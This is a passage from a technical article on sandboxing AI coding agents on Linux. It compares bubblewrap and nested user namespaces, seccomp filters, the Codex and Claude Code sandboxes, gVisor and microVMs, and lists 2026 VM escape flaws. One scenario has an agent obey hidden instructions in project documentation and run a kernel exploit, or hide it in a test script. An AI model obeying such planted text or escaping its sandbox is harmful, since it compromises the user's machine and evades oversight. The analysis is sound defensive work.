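2. It arranges the file tree and the network. It might make most folders read-only, for example, and give the loopback device an address.
3. It gives up all its capabilities.
4. It blocks the creation of further user namespaces.
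5. It starts the agent's command.

The first two steps run risky kernel code, but bwrap, not the command, makes the requests. The capabilities are gone by the time any untrusted code runs.

bwrap does step 3 by default, according to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, a copy of its manual. Step 4 happens only if the program that calls bwrap asks for it. McVittie describes bubblewrap as a toolkit for making sandboxes, which can be "secure but limited, insecure but versatile, or anywhere in between". Larger programs such as Flatpak have to design their own security model and choose bwrap's options to match.

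### Why giving up capabilities is not enough

On a standard kernel, a command that bwrap has stripped of capabilities can regain the full set by creating a nested user namespace. It can then create a network namespace there and send instructions to nf_tables. The command still has no power over the sandbox around it, but it can now try to exploit a bug in nf_tables.

bwrap also sets a flag called no_new_privs on everything it starts, which prevents a process from gaining power by running a setuid-root program. The flag doesn't help here. McVittie explains that the kernel doesn't count the capabilities in a new user namespace as a new privilege.

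Drop is a rootless sandbox for coding agents and third-party packages. Its developer, Jan Wrobel, writes that Drop gives up all capabilities before starting a program, so the program can't perform privileged operations "within the user namespace", such as mounting one folder on top of another. That is true of the namespace Drop creates, but a program that can create its own user namespace could perform those operations there.

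A second reason to block nesting, according to the bwrap manual, is that a process with its own namespaces can rearrange the file tree it sees. The process shouldn't be able to make a read-only folder writable this way, because the kernel locks the mounts that a nested namespace inherits. The greater danger is the extra kernel code that nesting lets the process reach.

### Ways to block nested namespaces

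bubblewrap's own option, `--disable-userns`, relies on the kernel's limit on the number of user namespaces. Each user namespace has its own copy of this limit, and the kernel also counts the namespaces nested further down against it. bwrap uses this as follows:

1. In the user namespace it has created, it sets the limit to 1.
2. It creates a second user namespace inside the first, which uses up the limit.
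3. It gives up its capabilities and starts the command in the second namespace.

If the command tries to create a third namespace, the kernel refuses because the first namespace has reached its limit. Raising that limit requires capabilities in the first namespace, which the command can't get from inside the second.

Any program that builds its own sandbox can set a limit in the same way. But Debian warns that setting the host's limit to 0 stops bubblewrap from working.

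The `--disable-userns` option requires bubblewrap 0.8.0 or newer and doesn't work with a setuid-root copy. Zuul, a system that builds and tests software projects, turns it on wherever it's available, as described in *Use bwrap --disable-userns if possible*. Zuul's developers had to install a newer bubblewrap in their container image to get it. Another option makes bwrap confirm that nesting is blocked, which would let an agent's developers catch a mistake before running a command.

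A seccomp filter can instead refuse the system calls that put a process in a different namespace. Leadbeater names unshare, which moves the calling process into a new namespace; clone, which can start another process in one; and setns, which moves the caller into an existing one. According to the Linux man-pages, joining a user namespace also gives a process every capability there, but the process must already have CAP_SYS_ADMIN in that namespace.

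Programs use clone all the time to start other processes, so the seccomp filter has to check the call's flags and block only requests for a new namespace. A newer version of the call, clone3, keeps its flags in the program's memory, where the filter can't read them. The filter therefore has to block clone3 completely, and most programs then fall back to clone.

The sandbox must install such a filter after it has built its namespaces, because otherwise the filter would block bwrap too. bwrap can load a filter that the calling program has prepared, but doesn't generate one itself. McVittie says code to generate filters would be a worrying addition to a program that some systems install setuid root. The sandboxed command can't remove the filter once it is in place, and any filters the command adds can only forbid more.

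Flatpak used only a seccomp filter at first. Since version 1.15.6 it has also used bubblewrap's option, which McVittie calls "possibly redundant, but it's better to be safe".

On Ubuntu, the restrictive AppArmor profile for bwrap should also stop code in a nested namespace from reaching nf_tables, even if the kernel creates the namespace. This protects Alice even if the agent's developers forgot about nesting, as long as the agent uses the system's copy of bwrap. Distributions without AppArmor don't have this protection.

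The depth limit that Solar Designer proposed would have a similar effect on any distribution.

### What containers allow

According to Leadbeater, Docker's default seccomp filter prevents nested namespaces by blocking unshare and the clone flags that request a namespace. Containers with CAP_SYS_ADMIN are an exception.

Kubernetes has long run pods without a seccomp filter unless the pod's author or the node's administrator requests one. This is consistent with Edera's test, in which the container could create a user namespace. A pod with its own user namespace also needs the filter, so anyone running agents in a cluster should check that their pods have one.

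Running a container rootless doesn't determine whether it can create nested namespaces, and it is unclear whether Podman's default filter blocks them. On Ubuntu, the host's restriction may not help either, because Podman is one of the approved programs and programs started by an approved program can inherit its permission, as happened with BusyBox. Until someone has tested a particular version, it is safer to assume that the database in Alice's rootless container can get capabilities by creating a nested namespace.

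### What coding agents' sandboxes do

A post on Fedora's forum, *Are nested namespaces a security concern?*, says that "the vast majority of sandboxes" block namespace creation with a seccomp filter. That may be true of sandboxes for desktop applications and containers, but the evidence is much weaker for sandboxes that run coding agents.

| Sandbox | Capabilities the program starts with | Can it create nested user namespaces? |
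|---|---|---|
| Docker, default settings | A few | No, because of a seccomp filter |
| Kubernetes pod | A few | Yes in Edera's test, and otherwise depends on the filter |
| Rootless Podman | A few | Unclear |
| Flatpak 1.15.6 and later | None | No, because of a seccomp filter and a limit |
| Codex | None | Apparently yes |
| Claude Code's sandbox-runtime | Probably none | Unclear |
| Drop | None | Unclear |

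Part of the evidence on Codex comes from zerobox, a separate sandboxing tool whose developers based it on Codex's Linux sandbox. The code in Docs.rs' *zerobox-linux-sandbox 0.2.4* uses bwrap to create a user namespace, a PID namespace and, where the policy restricts the network, a network namespace. It doesn't use bwrap's option to block nested user namespaces. OpenAI's April 2026 description of Codex's sandbox lists the same namespaces and no measure against nested ones, though OpenAI may have added one since.

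Codex installs a seccomp filter to control the network. In a later version of the copied code, Docs.rs' *zerobox-linux-sandbox 0.3.3*, the filter allows every system call it doesn't list, and it doesn't list unshare, clone or setns. A command could therefore create a nested user namespace if the host permits it.

The filter still happens to block much of what an attacker would want from a nested namespace. Programs normally configure nf_tables, traffic control and IPsec through a netlink socket, and exploiting CVE-2025-38617 requires a packet socket. The filter allows only Unix sockets when a command has no network access, and only ordinary internet sockets when the command has to go through a proxy. Both modes block netlink sockets, packet sockets and io_uring, and the filter continues to apply inside a nested namespace.

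This protection has two gaps. The filter doesn't block the system calls for mounting filesystems, so a command in a nested namespace could still reach kernel code like that behind CVE-2022-0185. And if the user gives commands full network access without a proxy, the copied code installs no filter. Someone who turns on the network so that Codex can install packages probably expects some risk to their data, but is less likely to expect that this also lets those packages send instructions to nf_tables.

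Less is known about Claude Code's sandbox-runtime. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a third-party review of version 0.0.65, lists its Linux protections as bubblewrap's mounts and network namespace, the proxies, and the optional filter on Unix sockets. That filter doesn't block netlink, so if sandbox-runtime allows nested user namespaces, its commands could reach more networking code than those in Codex's default sandbox. Finding out whether it allows them would require reading its source code or running a test.

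Wrobel's description of Drop doesn't mention nesting. Drop can optionally run programs on gVisor, which keeps them from using the host's kernel directly.

### What blocking nested namespaces breaks

Developers may have a good reason to allow nested namespaces. A coding agent might need to run a browser to test a web page, and browsers often use namespaces for their own sandboxes. If the agent's sandbox blocks nesting, the browser either runs without that layer or fails to start.

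Flatpak has had this problem for years. According to Jordan Glover, whose message McVittie was answering, Firefox's own sandbox doesn't use namespaces when Firefox runs in Flatpak. As a workaround, an application can ask Flatpak to create a second sandbox alongside the first, with the same or tighter restrictions. Steam uses this to run parts of itself with different system files. But starting such a sandbox takes more work than copying an existing process, and the two programs have to share data explicitly. McVittie sees no single correct answer to this trade-off.

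It seems best for a coding agent's sandbox to block nesting by default and let the user exempt particular commands. Most commands an agent runs, such as compilers and text searches, don't need a user namespace. If the sandbox always allows nesting so that an occasional browser test can run, a malicious package can use it too.

### One malicious command under four settings

Suppose the agent on Alice's Ubuntu 24.04 laptop reads hidden instructions in a project's documentation and runs a program that came with the project. The program tries to exploit CVE-2026-23111, the nf_tables flaw, and Alice hasn't installed a fixed kernel. bwrap has dropped its capabilities before starting the program, and the sandbox has no seccomp filter.

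Where Ubuntu's restriction is on, Alice has loaded the restrictive bwrap profile that OpenAI recommends. Where it is off, she turned it off instead of loading a profile. In the table, "ordinary code" means kernel code that any process can use, such as the code for files, memory and locks. "Privileged code" includes nf_tables, traffic control, IPsec and the mounting of some filesystems.

| Ubuntu's restriction | Nesting in the sandbox | What the sandboxed program can reach | What an unapproved program outside can reach |
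|---|---|---|---|
| On | Blocked | Ordinary code | Ordinary code, unless it uses a bypass |
| On | Allowed | Ordinary code | Ordinary code, unless it uses a bypass |
| Off | Blocked | Ordinary code | Ordinary and privileged code |
| Off | Allowed | Ordinary and privileged code | Ordinary and privileged code |

The exploit can work from inside the sandbox only in the case shown in the last row. If it succeeds, the attacker controls the kernel and can bypass the sandbox's limits on files and the network.

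In the second row, only the bwrap profile protects the kernel from the program. Alice could instead have given bwrap the "unconfined" profile from Anthropic's instructions. If Ubuntu's objection to such a profile is right, the sandboxed program could then have reached nf_tables, even while the restriction still applied to unapproved programs elsewhere on the laptop. Blocking nesting in the sandbox would remove this risk without changing the host.

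The third row is safer than the fourth, but the program has another way to reach nf_tables. The agent's sandbox lets the program write to the project folder, so it could hide the exploit in a test script. When Alice runs the tests from her own terminal, the exploit runs outside the sandbox, and nothing on the host stops it from creating a user namespace. In Claude Code, a hook or a local MCP server that runs code from the project would have the same effect. Alice still needs the host's restriction, even if the sandbox blocks all nesting.

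If Alice had used Codex with its default network limits, the socket filter would have stopped this exploit even in the last row. It should also stop Copy Fail and the RxRPC half of Dirty Frag, because a program reaches both through special kinds of socket. Neither needs a user namespace. But the filter wouldn't stop GhostLock, which is in the code for ordinary locks. A sandboxed program could use that flaw under all four settings.

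## When does agent-written code need its own kernel?

Agent-written code needs its own kernel when an escape would expose other people's data, as in a service that runs code for many customers. On one developer's laptop, a namespace sandbox is often enough for supervised work. A separate kernel keeps a program from reaching the host's kernel directly, but it doesn't prevent every escape. Researchers published several escapes from virtual machines in 2026.

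### What no namespace setting can stop

No namespace setting blocks a flaw like GhostLock, which any program can reach. Copy Fail, another such flaw, lets an attacker change the page cache. E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents, points out that the whole host shares this cache, so a change made from one container reaches all the others. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe both Copy Fail and Fragnesia as possible container escapes for an attacker without privileges.

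Seccomp filters help less with agents than with most programs. A filter is most useful when it permits only the system calls that one program needs, but an agent's commands are hard to predict. The developers of gVisor, a sandbox that avoids this problem, argue that a filter loose enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed. They write that a program confined only by the host kernel's own mechanisms is "only one system call away from host compromise".

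### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process. When a sandboxed program makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry does the work using its own versions of files, networking and processes. If the program asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without asking the host. The Sentry also has its own version of namespaces, so creating a user namespace inside gVisor brings a program no closer to the host's nf_tables.

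The Sentry still needs the host for some things, such as timers and waiting on locks. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) reports that a seccomp filter limits the Sentry to 84 system calls. The Sentry also runs in a user namespace with few capabilities, so gVisor uses namespaces as a second layer of defence.

gVisor doesn't remove all contact with the code that contained GhostLock, because the Sentry uses the host's locks. But gVisor's *Security Model* explains that a sandboxed program can't choose the arguments of the calls the Sentry makes, so an attacker would probably have to take over the Sentry before exploiting GhostLock. That should be hard, because the Sentry is written in Go, which prevents most memory errors.

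gVisor doesn't stop attacks on the processor itself, such as Spectre. It gives less protection to programs that use a graphics card, because it relays their requests to the host kernel's drivers, according to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. It has also had its own bugs. NVD's *CVE-2025-2713 Detail* describes one that let ordinary users read restricted files because gVisor briefly ran with root-like permissions while starting.

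### Small virtual machines

Firecracker, an open-source program from AWS, runs small virtual machines called microVMs. It uses KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines with the processor's help. Each microVM boots its own Linux kernel, which handles the system calls of the programs inside. An attacker who uses GhostLock inside a microVM gains control of only that guest kernel. To reach the host, they need another bug, either in KVM or in the Firecracker process, which imitates a few simple devices for the guest.

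Firecracker's seccomp filter allows its process only 55 system calls. A companion program, the jailer, places further Linux restrictions on that process in case an attacker escapes the microVM. The host still runs a complete Linux kernel. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper on Edera's competing product, treats this as a weakness of every KVM-based system.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products for running AI-generated code. They ran the same Python workload in each and recorded how many different system calls reached the host. They also counted the flaws in each product's isolation software that were published in the 24 months to 20 May 2026.

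| Product | Isolation | Different system calls on the host | Published flaws | Of these, actual or potential escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 62 | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | Its own kernel, the Sentry | 41 | 3 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Libkrun's count of zero probably means that few people have looked for flaws in it. Daytona is also an unfavorable example of containers, because it runs them in privileged mode, without Docker's default seccomp filter. But the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period, and any that an ordinary process can reach affect a container directly.

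The researchers also tested whether a sandboxed program could reach 14 kernel features that exploits often use. microsandbox and Daytona both scored 11, but that doesn't make them equally risky, because such a test mostly reaches the guest's kernel in a microVM and the host's kernel in a container.

### What a separate kernel costs

Firecracker boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds, fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). Restoring a saved microVM can take only milliseconds, though *SpecBox* (2026) notes that connecting the agent's tools and files still takes time. Creating, starting and removing an ordinary container took 0.82 seconds in *VLM-in-Sandbox* (2026). These figures come from different machines and cover different steps, but they suggest that start-up time is no longer a strong argument against microVMs.

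Startup time can still matter for very short commands. *Sandlock* (2026) describes containers and microVMs as too heavy for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds, and presents a sandbox built from unprivileged Linux features that is meant to start in under 10. An agent can avoid most of this delay by keeping one microVM open for a whole session.

gVisor promises start-up times like those of an ordinary process but slows down some operations. In a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads. Neither mattered much, because the agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each model response. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads far more files, so it would probably notice the difference.

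Programs in gVisor can use only the kernel features that its developers have reimplemented, and *Sandlock* warns of trouble with some build tools. gVisor also needs root to set up its networking, so Alice can start it from her ordinary account only if the sandbox has no network, which rules out installing packages.

MicroVMs run a real Linux kernel, so Linux programs should work in them. But each microVM needs its own memory, and fitting microVMs into a developer's routine can be awkward. *SideKernel* (2026) tested 23 everyday tasks in five microVM sandboxes for macOS. The paper's own product and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12.

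### The virtual machine escapes of 2026

| Flaw | Where it was | What the attacker needed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5747, April | Firecracker | Root in the guest, an optional feature and further conditions | Code execution on the host |
| CVE-2026-45782, May | Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk | Access from the guest | Code execution on the host |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), July | KVM on Intel and AMD | Root in the guest, nested virtualization | Root on the host |
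| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), August | KVM on Intel and AMD | Root in the guest, nested virtualization | Root on the host |

Nested virtualization lets a virtual machine run its own virtual machines. To support it, KVM has to keep extra tables that translate the inner machines' memory addresses. Januscape and Zapscape are both bugs in the code that manages those tables.

Hyunwoo Kim, who also found Dirty Frag, announced Januscape on 6 July. Kim (2026) warned in *Januscape* that a guest could corrupt the host kernel's memory through its own actions alone. The bug was 16 years old, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, and an attacker could use it to take over or crash every guest on the host. The public exploit only crashed the host, but Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, mentions reports of a complete exploit.

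A month later, Kim published Zapscape. KVM checked that a table was valid, then freed memory and carried on without checking again. Freeing the memory could invalidate the table. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Kim's exploit created a file as root on the host, although Kim said it would need adapting to work in a real cloud. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* describes the likely result as instability or denial of service, which understates what Kim demonstrated. Google patched its hosts against both flaws without restarting customers' machines, and had seen no attacks using either.

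An attacker's need for root in the guest is a weak barrier, because some sandboxes run the agent's code as root by default. The need for nested virtualization is a stronger barrier, because an operator can turn that feature off. iximiuz Labs lists Januscape and Zapscape as affecting Firecracker, which relies on KVM, but a microVM without nested virtualization shouldn't be able to trigger them.

Some operators still leave nested virtualization on. Six weeks before Januscape became public, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that any program in an Arrakis sandbox could use KVM. Clouds also have a reason to offer nested virtualization, because customers want to run microVMs. In February 2026, according to Classmethod's *I tried nested virtualization which is now available*, AWS made it available on some ordinary Intel instances, so customers no longer had to rent a whole physical machine to run Firecracker.

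Virtual machines can therefore fail, and their small flaw counts in the earlier table are slightly too low because they leave out bugs in KVM. But an attacker can escape a container through any suitable bug in the kernel code the container can reach, while escaping a microVM without nested virtualization requires a bug in the much smaller amount of code that handles the guest.

### No boundary, or better than nothing?

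People who run services for many customers tend to reject containers, with or without user namespaces, for keeping those customers separate. AWS wrote in its bulletin on the runc escapes, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), that it doesn't consider containers a security boundary or use them to isolate customers from each other. Edera agrees, and iximiuz Labs adds that sandboxes built on user namespaces may expose more of the kernel than they protect.

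The case for user namespaces is that they are safer than what many people do now. Willison (2026) writes in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that many give their agents full access to their computers and hope for the best. A malicious package can then steal SSH keys with a few lines of script. In a bubblewrap sandbox that hides the keys, it would need a kernel exploit or some other way out. The sandbox can also avoid the extra kernel exposure that worries iximiuz Labs by blocking nested namespaces.

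User namespaces may also limit what an attacker gains by escaping a virtual machine. Kata Containers gives each container or pod its own virtual machine. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package*, one configuration shared files with the guest through a host process that ran as root, with its own sandbox and seccomp filter turned off. An attacker with root in the guest could use that process to become root on the host. The attacker would have gained much less if the process had run as an ordinary user. In all five products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, the host process ran as root by default. They think four could run in a user namespace but didn't test this, and a microVM might then lose access to KVM.

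### A laptop, a build runner and a shared service

| | Likely attacker | What an escape wins | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Someone who plants malicious code or instructions | The developer's account, or root through a kernel flaw | A sandbox without nesting and a host restriction, with a microVM for riskier work |
| Build runner discarded after each job | Someone who submits a change or controls a dependency | The job's secrets, and other jobs if they share the host | A virtual machine for each job |
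| Service for many customers | A customer | Other customers' code, data and keys | A separate kernel for each customer, with an unprivileged process on the host |

Root access gives an attacker less on Alice's laptop than it would elsewhere, because her account already holds most of what an attacker wants. A rootless container or bubblewrap sandbox that exposes only the project folder protects the rest of her account, provided that code inside it can't create nested user namespaces. The host's restriction on user namespaces covers programs outside the sandbox. If she leaves an agent working unattended on unfamiliar code, a microVM is worth the trouble, because she may not install kernel fixes the day they appear.

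A microVM has drawbacks on a laptop too. It doesn't protect Alice if she later runs a test script that the agent has changed. On Linux, her account also needs access to the KVM device, and every unsandboxed program she runs gets the same access. Arnold warns that anyone with that access could use Januscape to become root. One of Willison's three prototypes avoids KVM by emulating a whole computer in software. In all three, the agent runs outside the sandbox and only its commands run inside, and a proxy can add API keys to network requests without exposing them to the commands.

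A build runner is disposable only if the whole virtual machine is deleted after the job, not just a container on a host that later jobs will use. E2B reports that Theori, which discovered Copy Fail, named build runners among the first systems to patch.

If each job has its own virtual machine, it makes sense to allow user namespaces inside it so that the agent's sandbox can start. Rootless operation adds little protection for the machine itself, but it can help keep a job's credentials away from the code being tested. Nested virtualization should be off unless a job needs it. EGI (2026), a federation of research computing centres, advises treating a virtual machine that needs nesting, such as one for a build system, as a host that also needs the Januscape mitigation.

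A service for many customers faces the most capable attacker, a malicious customer who can choose the code, study the system and try again from a new account. Rootless containers and Ubuntu's restriction don't separate customers well enough, because neither stops an attacker from exploiting a flaw like GhostLock.

The choice between gVisor and a microVM is less clear. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted no published escapes from gVisor. It also doesn't need virtualization support, so a service can run it inside rented virtual machines. MicroVMs are better for customers who need a complete Linux kernel. The study doesn't settle the choice, because they assumed a single operator running untrusted code and excluded attacks between customers.

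Whichever it chooses, the service has to install updates quickly. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted version of E2B used Firecracker 1.14.1 by default, a version listed in AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). However, the flaw affects only installations that turn on the optional PCI feature.
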